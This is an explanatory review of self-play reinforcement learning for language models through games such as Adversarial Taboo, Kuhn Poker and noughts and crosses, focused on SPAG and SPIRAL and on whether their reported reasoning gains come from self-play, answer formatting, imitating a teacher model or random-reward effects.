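# Game-based self-play for language models: SPAG, SPIRAL and whether the gains transfer

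## How can a language model learn by playing against itself?

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing every side, either itself or through copies, and training on the results. Researchers have used this method since the early 1990s to build programs that play board games well. In the past few years, some have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They hope that what a model learns in a game will carry over to other tasks, especially mathematics and general reasoning tests.

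The two best-known attempts are SPAG and SPIRAL. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced SPAG in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, training models on a word-guessing game. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a trading game in *SPIRAL*. Both groups report higher test scores after the games. The higher scores could have several causes, and which are plausible depends on what the training does to a model.

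### From moves to rewards

In noughts and crosses, for example, the model receives a prompt that describes the board and assigns it the X side. It writes some reasoning and then a move. An ordinary program reads the move, checks that it is legal and updates the board. The program then sends the new position back to the same model with a prompt that assigns it the O side. Play continues until someone has three in a row or the board is full. The program then gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or 0 to each for a draw.

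In a zero-sum game, the two players' scores always add up to zero, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. These scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more or less likely depending on the score they receive. The updated model then plays a new batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

Self-play has worked well in board games. Tesauro (1995) described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* a neural network that learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides, starting from random play. Given only the raw board position, it reached a strong intermediate level. A later version, which also received handcrafted features of the position, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero also started from random play and used no human games. Silver and Hassabis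 (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Self-play appeals to people who train language models partly because it generates its own training material. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses math or coding problems whose answers a program can check, and someone has to write or collect those problems. A game needs only rules, not an answer key, and playing it produces new positions for as long as there is computing power. The opponent also improves whenever the model does, whereas a model playing a fixed opponent can find one weakness, exploit it repeatedly, and have little left to learn.

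This last advantage also makes progress harder to measure. Because the same model plays both sides, its average reward across the two is zero throughout training, whether or not it improves. Researchers therefore have to measure improvement another way.

### What differs from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's network had no knowledge of Go when training began, so its skill had to come from self-play and the search algorithm that ran alongside the network. A language model, however, has already been trained on an enormous quantity of human writing before self-play begins, including textbooks, worked solutions and advice on how to play games. This is true even of a base model, which has been trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. Any skill a language model shows after self-play may therefore be one it already had.

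Game-based self-play is meant to improve a language model's reasoning on other tasks, and Liu and colleagues describe competition as a "training scaffold" for that reasoning. Success is therefore measured by transfer, which is improvement on tasks that the model did not train on. In Go, the reward matches the goal, because a program that wins more is a better Go program. But a language model trained on noughts and crosses might master the game and get no better at algebra, or its algebra score might rise for reasons that have little to do with the game.

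### How a result changes the model

A policy-gradient update changes the model based on whether it won or lost. The "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. SPIRAL uses a version close to REINFORCE, a class of algorithms that Williams (1992) described for small neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. SPAG uses a related algorithm.

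In words, the training program takes a text that the model wrote and works out which small change to the model's weights would make that text more likely. It then makes the change in proportion to how much better the game went than expected. If the game went worse than expected, the sign flips and the text becomes less likely. As a formula:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)$$

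Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is the position described in the prompt, *y* is the text the model wrote in reply, and π is the probability the model gives that text. The last term of the formula is the direction to move the weights to raise this probability. *R* is the player's result, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The baseline return *b* is the average result expected for that player, and the difference *R* − *b* is the advantage. For a whole game, the program adds up the last term over all the player's turns and multiplies the sum by the player's advantage for that game.

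Suppose the first player in a game wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, with no draws. Its baseline return is its expected result, 0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. A win then has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, and a loss has an advantage of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so a loss moves the weights 1.5 times as much as a win. For the second player, the baseline return is −0.2, and the advantages are +1.2 for a win and −0.8 for a loss. The 60% win rate is realistic, since the first player was winning about 59% of the time late in SPIRAL's training.

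Without the baseline, every win would count +1 and every loss −1, whichever seat the player had. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to one, so a constant push on all of them cancels out. But each training step uses a limited batch of games, in which the push cancels only roughly, so without a baseline some of the update would reflect who happened to move first. The baseline removes much of that noise, and a running average of past results is enough to estimate the baseline. SPIRAL keeps a separate average for each seat, because a single shared average would always be zero in a zero-sum game and so would not help.

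Each player gets a single score at the end of the game, and the update applies it to everything that player wrote, both reasoning and moves. A blunder therefore becomes more likely if the player who made it went on to win. It takes many games for good habits to be reinforced more than bad ones.

Transfer could also happen through this update. If the model wins more often when it lists its options before it moves, the update makes it more likely to write that way. The model uses the same weights to solve mathematics problems, so the habit could carry over to them. But the update reinforces any habit that helps the model win, not only habits of reasoning. These include finishing an answer before the length limit and always putting the move where the game program reads it.

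### Three explanations for a higher score

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of reasoning tests, plays against itself for a day, and then scores 40%.

Self-play is exciting because its gains may come from the model learning new reasoning. A poker player with the lowest card, for example, has to compare folding with calling, one case at a time. Perhaps a model that could not reliably reason case by case learned to do so by playing poker and now does the same when solving equations.

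A more modest explanation is that the model became better at using abilities it already had, or at presenting their results. Base models have particular room for this kind of improvement. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test such models, points out that they are trained to produce plausible continuations, not correct answers. A base model may follow a question with a wrong answer and then explain why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that grades the first answer would count this as a failure of reasoning, which it may not be.

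Changes in answer format can account for much of a measured gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. To one question about a runner's average speed, the base model answered "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model also chose B, but wrote the letter inside the box command that mathematicians use to mark a final result. A grading program that looked only in the box counted the second answer and missed the first. Across 500 science questions, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that could read both forms measured 9.8 points on the same texts. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, Lyu found that 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the format of the answers. These models had not played games, but game training could easily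 have the same effect, since a game program must also find the move in the model's text. Liu and colleagues quote a poker move that a model wrote in the same kind of box.

The third explanation is that the model learned from a stronger teacher. Researchers often train a model to copy given texts, which the papers call supervised fine-tuning. When a stronger model wrote the texts, this is called distillation, and the smaller model can pick up some of the stronger model's reasoning as well as its style. Before any self-play in SPAG, Cheng and colleagues taught their models to follow the rules by having them imitate games played by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. The models may also have picked up some of GPT-4's ability.

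More than one of these can be true of the same experiment. The line between the first two is also blurred. If a model used to split a problem into cases one time in ten and now does so nearly always, that could count as new reasoning or as better use of the old. The distinction still matters for predicting what more training will do, because gains from drawing out existing ability should eventually stop.

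### Which comparisons can separate them

Testing the model only before and after the games cannot distinguish between these explanations. That requires further comparisons, each of which has its own weakness.

The simplest comparison is with a well-prompted base model. Researchers give the model clear instructions and perhaps a few solved examples before the extra training, and see how much of the gain already appears. The choice of prompt can distort the result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard text that separates the user's words from the model's, made two Qwen base models much worse at mathematics. (Much of this research relies on Qwen, a Chinese model family.) If the comparison starts from that lowered score, training will show a large improvement when it repairs the damage. Even with a prompt that explicitly asked for a boxed answer,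 Lyu found that 79% of the reported gain came from formatting. The grading program must also be able to read both models' answers.

Training with random rewards tests whether the results of the games matter. The model plays the same games and gets the same number of updates, but a coin toss decides who gets the +1. If the scores rise just as much, the model cannot have learned from winning and losing. This test is needed because random rewards have raised scores in mathematics training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

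Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. One suspicion is that the model had already seen the test problems, because it could complete more than half of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, while a Llama model completed under 4%. But leaked problems can't fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also got gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems that they had generated themselves. In one experiment they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the random tokens nor the random rewards could teach the model mathematics, so it must already have had the ability, and the instruction was enough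 to let training bring it out.

This control needs several runs because results with random rewards can vary widely. In another experiment from the same work, a model that started at 13.5% reached 80% in the best of 16 random-reward runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A single coin-toss run could therefore make the games look either essential or useless.

To find out whether games in particular are responsible for the gains, researchers have to give another copy of the model the same amount of training on something else, such as mathematics problems with known answers or single-player puzzles. If that copy improves as much, games might still be worth using, but only because they need no answer key. When the model starts by imitating a stronger teacher's games, researchers also need a copy that is trained only on that imitation. Self-play can be credited only with improvement beyond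 that copy's, and only if both copies get the same amount of training, since extra training alone could explain the difference.

Finally, the experiment has to work on other model families. The coin-toss gains on MATH-500 were largely limited to Qwen; *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Mao and colleagues found that the stage of training also matters. Early versions of one OLMo model hardly improved even when the rewards were correct, later ones learned from correct rewards but little from random ones, and still later ones could make large gains from either. The share of a gain that comes from format also varies, and Lyu found that it was almost zero on a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different recipe. A gain from self-play on one Qwen base model is therefore weak evidence about what the same games would do for a Llama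 model, or for a Qwen model that has already learned to follow instructions.

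## Did SPAG show that a word game improves reasoning?

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues tested SPAG on LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, two open models from 2023. After three rounds of self-play, the models' average scores had risen by 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. But models that had never played against themselves gained about 60% as much.

### The game

SPAG uses Adversarial Taboo, a game that Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence*. One player, the attacker, sees a secret word and tries to get the other, the defender, to say it in conversation. The attacker may not say the word, and the defender has one chance to guess it. The attacker wins if the defender says the word without realizing it, the defender wins by guessing correctly, and the game is a tie if the turns run out. A wrong guess loses the game in SPAG,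 whereas play continues in the original version. A simple program can decide the result by searching the text for the word and its other forms, such as the plural.

Cheng and colleagues print several games their models played. In one, the secret word was "momentum". The attacker asked what came to mind about physics, and the defender mentioned gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then asked which property of a ball keeps it moving in the same direction. The defender answered that it was the ball's momentum and lost. In another game, the word was "panda". The attacker described a black and white creature from China, and the defender asked for more clues. After two more sets of clues, the last mentioning bamboo, the defender guessed the word.

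### How SPAG trains a model

For the imitation stage, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 play both sides of one game for each of 30,000 common English words. They then fine-tuned each smaller model on the winner's turns, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In the self-play stage that followed, a copy of the model played both sides of a game for each word on a list of 50,000, and the model then trained on the finished games. Cheng and colleagues did this three times, making a new copy each time. SPIRAL, by contrast, updates the model continuously as it plays.

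The rewards in SPAG favour turns near the end of the game, on the theory that these have more to do with the result. If the game lasts *T* turns, the winner's reward for turn *t* is

$$r_t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}}\,\gamma^{\,T-t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

and the loser's is the same with a minus sign. Each turn therefore counts 80% as much as the one after it, and the winner's rewards add up to 1. (Cheng and colleagues print *T* + 1 instead of *T* in the denominator, which would make the total fall short of the 1 they intend.) In a game of three turns, the winner gets about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. A winner who needs only one turn gets the whole reward for it, so the rule favours quick wins, and the games did become shorter during training.

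To turn rewards into advantages, SPAG starts from a standard formula:

$$A_t = r_t + V(\text{after the turn}) - V(\text{before the turn})$$

Here *V* is the result the player can expect from that point on. Cheng and colleagues set *V* to zero everywhere, which makes the advantage equal to the reward. They argue that two copies of the same model play equally well. This is a crude approximation, because one of two equally skilled players can still be ahead. For example, a defender who has just heard a clue like "bamboo" is probably about to win.

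SPAG also trains only on the winner's turns, because Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages made training unstable and could damage the model's general use of language. This removes the usual penalty on losing moves. The training is then close to the imitation stage, except that the model copies its own winning turns instead of GPT-4's, with more weight on the later ones.

Finally, to preserve the model's general abilities, they mixed in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers that GPT-3 generated. Alpaca is a second source of text from another company's model, and training on it could raise test scores even without the game.

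### How much of the gain came from self-play

Cheng and colleagues used eight tests. Seven are multiple-choice and cover general knowledge, school science, logic, dialogue and common sense. The eighth, BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of 23 difficult tasks that require an exact answer. None is a dedicated mathematics test, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to mathematics. Each average below is a geometric mean, the eighth root of the product of the eight scores.

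| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of SPAG | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then two rounds of SPAG | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of SPAG | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Imitation alone, before any self-play, accounts for 31% of LLaMA's total rise and 49% of Baichuan's. With Alpaca added, the shares are 60% and 63%. The fairest test of self-play is to compare its first round with imitation plus Alpaca, because both start from the same imitation model and use the Alpaca data. Self-play scores 0.49 points higher on LLaMA and 0.29 higher on Baichuan. The tables give no margins of error, and I would not rely much on differences this small.

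The later rounds are better evidence for self-play. The average rose in every round for both models, and more Alpaca training probably does not explain this. When Cheng and colleagues trained the original models on Alpaca alone, LLaMA peaked at 50.82 after two rounds and then slipped, while Baichuan fell further below its starting score each round. They attribute most of the gains to SPAG. But SPAG here includes imitating GPT-4, which could still account for some of the gains that the Alpaca data does not explain. They also did not run a control with randomly chosen winners.

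Prompting can also produce some of the same gains. When Cheng and colleagues prompted the original LLaMA model to reason step by step, its score on BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest set of tasks, rose from 32.48 to 38.73, compared with 34.94 after three rounds of SPAG. The original model was therefore already capable of more on these tasks than SPAG brought out. However, the prompt lowered some other scores, and the model's overall average with it was only 50.05.

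### Does the competition matter?

Competition might help because as each side improves, the other faces a harder problem. Yao and colleagues illustrated this with strategies they wrote by hand for question-answering programs. An attacker that asked about the secret word directly won 99.5% of games against a defender that never guessed, but only 39.7% once the defender could guess. The attacker's win rate rose to 70.8% when it approached the word through related topics, then fell to 55.7% when the defender answered more carefully.

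To test whether competition improves reasoning, Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two games without an adversary. In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Guess My City is similar, but the player has to identify a city and can ask some open-ended questions. For each game, the model learned to imitate 20,000 dialogues and then did one round of self-play with 10,000 games. It scored 47.79 after training on 20 Questions and 48.78 after Guess My City, both below the original model's 49.17.

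These results are weaker evidence for competition than they look, because the drop with 20 Questions came from the imitation stage, which lowered the average to 46.43. Self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, almost as much as the 1.47 points from the first round of Taboo. Most of the remaining shortfall came from MMLU, the general knowledge test, where the score fell from the original 45.80 to 37.91. Without that drop, the average would have been about 48.9. One round of Alpaca training caused a similar drop on MMLU, and a second round reversed most of it, so the problem may have little to do with the game.

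The score for Guess My City fell from 49.46 to 48.78 during self-play. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the game's topics were too narrow. That is plausible, but it weakens their claim about competition, because Taboo used 50,000 words from across the language and the other games did not. A fairer comparison would use the same words in a cooperative game, such as ordinary Taboo, where one player helps the other say the word.

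The printed games also raise some doubt about how adversarial the play was. In four of the five that the defender won, the attacker asked more or less directly for the secret word, as in a quiz. Five games are too few to settle this. The models won more often against GPT-4 after each round of training, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the training taught the models to bluff or cheat.

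Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on Taboo, using 23,000 of SPAG's GPT-4 games and 9,000 new ones. They compared this with training on a cooperative game, in which a speaker names one feature of an object at a time and a listener works out which object it is. On seven unfamiliar strategy games, the competitive game had no clear advantage over the cooperative one. After imitation, the models trained on Taboo averaged 56.47 for Llama and 58.03 for Qwen, and those trained on the cooperative game averaged 56.54 and 58.50. Reinforcement learning from self-play, using a standard algorithm, then raised the Taboo averages by 0.2 and 1.9 points and changed the cooperative ones by −0.4 and +2.2. Strategy games test a narrower skill than general reasoning,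 and Qwen gained less than the paper's table suggests, because the table gives the untrained model an average of 51.49 when its seven scores average 57.75.

Changing the goal of a single game avoids the problem of different topics. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) did this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, with a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players discuss how to share some books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each of them, and then submit private proposals. If the proposals do not fit together, both score zero. If *X* and *Y* are the values of what the two players receive, the first player's reward is

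$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and the second player's is the mirror image. With λ = 1 the players share a goal, with λ = 0 each looks after itself, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself in each round, fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds.

The average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 when each player played for its own score. The models also did much better with human partners. In the zero-sum game, however, they did not improve against GPT-4, and in early trials they failed to reach a deal with humans about 95% of the time. They had learned to propose what the other player should receive instead of what they should receive. Two copies of a model that both do this can still make a deal, but a human partner will not know to reverse the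 proposal.

Zero-sum self-play could still work in Taboo. In the zero-sum version of Deal or No Deal, a player who expects to lose does better by preventing a deal, so few games offer a useful reward. Taboo doesn't require players to agree, and SPAG's models had already learned to play from GPT-4. But Liao and colleagues show that self-play can work very well without strict competition, at least for learning the game itself.

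They also found that the models had mostly learned to complete the game. When each player played for its own score, the share of self-play games ending in a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. In games with humans that ended in a deal, scores did not improve over the rounds. When GPT-3.5 imitated GPT-4's cooperative games before self-play, most of the gain came from the imitation, as with SPAG. Imitation raised its self-play score from 0.7 to 11.3, and self-play then raised it no higher than 11.4.

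### Later reruns

Cheng and colleagues tested only two models, neither larger than 13 billion parameters. Other researchers have since used their method on newer models, mainly as a baseline for new methods. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base on three games of persuasion and bargaining. In the game most like Taboo, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. The model's average score in that game against three stronger models rose from 3.39 to 26.17, compared with 45.88 after training with SPIRAL's method. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, SPAG's method raised the score from 15.17 to 41.21, slightly ahead of two of the newer methods. SPAG's method can therefore improve other models' play in other games, though usually not as much as methods that update the model while it plays.

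*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports an average win rate of 41.70% for SPAG's method across six games, compared with 43.50% for plain imitation. The paper attributes this partly to SPAG's hand-set reward weights, which may not suit a different game. These win rates measure play and not general reasoning, but they show that this kind of self-play does not always improve on imitation, even in the games themselves.

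The reliance on a teacher has also drawn criticism, for example in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). Some more recent work still relies partly on a teacher. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites SPAG as evidence of transfer, but in its main experiment, imitating a larger model's games raised the average test score from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9.

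## How does SPIRAL work, and what gains does it report?

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues train a model on the games from the start, with no imitation stage and no stronger teacher to learn from. In the March 2026 version of their paper, three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points on average across eight tests. Models that already had instruction or reasoning training gained 2 points or less.

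### The three games

In TicTacToe, both players can see the whole board. Playing well means blocking threats and creating forks, where a player threatens to complete two lines at once.

Kuhn Poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet. After a bet, the other player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. If a player calls or both players check, the higher card wins. A player with the jack should always fold to a bet, because calling loses two chips instead of one. Good play also requires bluffing. After a check, a second player with the jack should bet a third of the time. If both sides play perfectly, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

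In Simple Negotiation, two players hold wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently. They make offers and counteroffers, and each tries to raise the value of its own holdings. A trade can benefit both, but SPIRAL makes the game zero-sum by scoring it only as a win, a loss or a draw.

Liu and colleagues chose the first game to exercise spatial reasoning, the second probability and the third planning. They expected the spatial game to help with geometry, for example, and the probability game to help with problems about uncertainty.

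### The training loop

At each of a run's 400 steps, many copies of the current model play in parallel, and the training program then updates all of the model's weights using both players' text. Unlike SPAG, which trained only on the winner's turns, SPIRAL also makes the loser's text less likely.

SPIRAL's rule for calculating the advantage, role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), keeps a separate baseline return *b* for each seat in each game. After a result *R*, it updates that baseline and then subtracts it:

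$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b, \qquad \alpha = 0.95$$

The baselines again start at +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. If the first player wins, as expected, its baseline becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, and its advantage is 1 − 0.24 = +0.76. The second player's baseline becomes −0.24, and its advantage is −0.76. If the second player wins instead, the baselines become +0.14 and −0.14, and the advantages are −1.14 for the first player and +1.14 for the second.

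Updating the baseline before subtracting it makes little difference. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *A* = α(*R* − *b*), where *b* is the baseline before the update, so every advantage is 5% smaller than it would otherwise be.

Without RAE, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost nothing after 200 steps, until it was producing an empty reasoning section followed by a move. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The model still learned to play, so winning these games evidently does not require written reasoning.

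Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The size of the effect is surprising, because the two seats were nearly equal overall. At step 128 of a run with RAE, the first player was winning 48.7% of games, so the average result for each seat was close to zero, which is the value that training without a baseline assumes. The seats may have been less equal within each type of game, though, since moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses and a disadvantage in Kuhn Poker.

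### The reported gains

Six of the eight tests are in mathematics, ranging from the standard MATH-500 problems to competition questions. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of each model on 25,000 winning games that Qwen3-32B, a larger model, had played against itself.

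| Model | Before | Imitation of Qwen3-32B | SPIRAL | SPIRAL's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

SPIRAL beat imitation on every model. On Qwen3-4B, SPIRAL averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 over three runs with different random seeds and imitation averaged 39.6 ± 0.4, a difference too large to be luck. Doubling the number of games to imitate did not help imitation. But SPIRAL also uses reinforcement learning on the model's own texts, and imitation does not, so the comparison cannot show that self-play in particular made the difference.

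The gains are much smaller for models that have had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and imitation beat SPIRAL on two of the eight tests. It had room to improve, since it started with the lowest average of the five models. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from a stronger reasoning model, gained 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B and report that its average rose from 74.10 to 75.91. But the eight scores they list average 74.26 before and 75.26 after, a gain of 1.0 point, and three of the scores fell.

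This is what one would expect if the games mostly taught base models things that other training also teaches. Another experiment suggests the same. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 46.0, slightly above SPIRAL's 44.5. Playing the games before training on the problems gave 46.5, only half a point more than the problems alone. Playing them afterward gave 48.1, but that model had more training in total, and Liu and colleagues did not compare it with one given more mathematics training instead.

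The choice of game had a modest effect. Training on Kuhn Poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, noughts and crosses to 41.3 and Simple Negotiation to 40.0. Combining poker with noughts and crosses gave 41.3, worse than poker alone. On MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the three single-game models scored within a point of one another. These scores should differ more if each game taught its own kind of reasoning, so much of the gain on these tests probably comes from something the games have in common.

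Transfer to other games was stronger. After training on all three games, Qwen3-4B-Base raised its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite from 16.7% to 51.4% in Liar's Dice, a game it had not trained on. In Kuhn Poker with five cards instead of three, its win rate rose from 21.9% to 50.1%, while the imitation model reached only 28.6%.

### Did reasoning patterns carry over?

Liu and colleagues think the model learned ways of reasoning in the games and then used them in mathematics. To look for evidence, they gave GPT-4.1 the model's reasoning from 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems, from different stages of training. GPT-4.1 identified three recurring patterns and labelled the texts that contained them.

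Late in training, the model used case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and it noticed regularities in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value, the average of a choice's possible results weighted by probability, rose during training from 15% to 78% of the games and from 12% to 28% of the solutions. Over the same period, the average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

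The two similar percentages for case analysis do not measure transfer, although Liu and colleagues describe them as "near-perfect transfer". A model that had always split mathematics problems into cases would also produce similar percentages. The rise in expected-value calculations is more relevant, but few of the test problems call for them.

A pattern that becomes more common as scores rise may not be causing the improvement. Training might make all of the model's answers more orderly, and GPT-4.1 would then find more of every pattern, whether or not that pattern helped. Liu and colleagues give an example of progress in which the model has to round three ages from the history of the universe. The trained version puts its answers under "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3", but these are just the three parts of the question, so the headings organize the answer without adding any case analysis.

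Another example shows that a pattern can be present in a wrong answer. The model looks for whole numbers that satisfy

$$m^2 + 2\cdot 3^n = m\,(2^{n+1}-1)$$

by trying *n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn. It finds *m* = 6 and *m* = 9 for *n* = 3 and declares that there are no solutions from *n* = 4 onwards. But *n* = 5 gives two more, *m* = 9 and *m* = 54.

A direct test would be to change how often the model uses a pattern and measure whether its scores change too. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with a different pattern, writing Python code while solving a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, even though it could not run the code, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. When the researchers made it begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same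 opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Liu and colleagues could similarly have told the base model to work case by case, or penalized case analysis during the games, and then tested it on mathematics.

### Could uninformative rewards have done the same?

*Spurious Rewards* also raises a more basic objection to SPIRAL. It found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score nearly as much as correct ones, and that rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Under random rewards, the model also used Python more often, in as much as 95.6% of answers. A reasoning habit and a test score can therefore rise together even when the rewards carry no information. Two of SPIRAL's three base models are also Qwen models, though from a later generation.

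Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes Python, which happens to help. When the researchers removed the clipping, scores rose or fell by chance.

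*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable but cannot by itself improve them. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama models, which suggests the problem is not confined to Qwen. Whatever the mechanism, it could affect SPIRAL, whose listed settings include a clipping limit of 20% and two passes over each batch of games.

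Liu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, self-play with winners chosen by coin toss. Their closest experiment compares opponents in Kuhn Poker. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base against itself, against a program that chose random legal moves, and against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

Training against the random program collapsed. The program never made an illegal move, so the model had to play a whole game legally before it could win, and it almost never did. The collapse doesn't rule out a random-reward effect, because a player who always loses gets a constant reward. Shao and colleagues found that their model did not change when every answer received zero reward, but eventually improved by 15 to 20 points when one answer in a thousand was rewarded at random.

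The run against Gemini is better evidence for SPIRAL. The model won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, so it had both wins and losses to learn from. Yet its average test score fell slightly, from 34.0 to 33.4, while self-play on the same game reached 43.4. Training against Mistral lowered the average to 29.6. Updating this model on poker games is therefore not enough to raise its scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit its fixed opponent rather than learning skills that transfer.

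Other differences between the runs could explain the result. The model learned little from Gemini before step 128 because it was losing nearly every game, whereas in self-play one side usually wins, even at the start of training. The effects of training against Gemini also varied by test. It raised the MMLU-Pro score by 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for self-play, but lowered the score on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, by 12.6 points.

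Liu and colleagues also report that during self-play the model won between 50% and 53% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They take this as a sign that the opponent kept pace, but a model that learned nothing would also win about half. The stronger evidence that the model clearly became a better player is that, after training on all three games, it won 67.4% of its games against Gemini, up from 12.5%.

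### Learning to make a legal move

Some of that improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves and finish an answer. Games lasted an average of 1.69 moves before training and 7.63 by step 128. A win at noughts and crosses takes at least five moves, and the shortest hand of Kuhn Poker takes two, so many of the early games must have ended with an illegal or unreadable move. The untrained model also did worse than random play at two of the games.

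Self-play is well suited to teaching this. When both players often break the rules, one can win by making a legal move when the other doesn't, so the model gets useful rewards from the beginning. Liu and colleagues give much the same reason for why training against the random program failed, but they do not measure how much of the gain on mathematics comes from better-formed answers.

The model wrote an average of 4,061 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move before training and 1,609 at step 128, with a limit of 8,192. This could matter for the test results, because learning to stop in time would help on any test that cuts off long answers. However, Liu and colleagues gave solved examples to the base models but not to the trained models during testing, which should have reduced the base models' disadvantage in formatting answers.

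In a blog post about SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to discover "reasoning capabilities already latent in pretrained models". Gains from drawing out existing capabilities should eventually run out.

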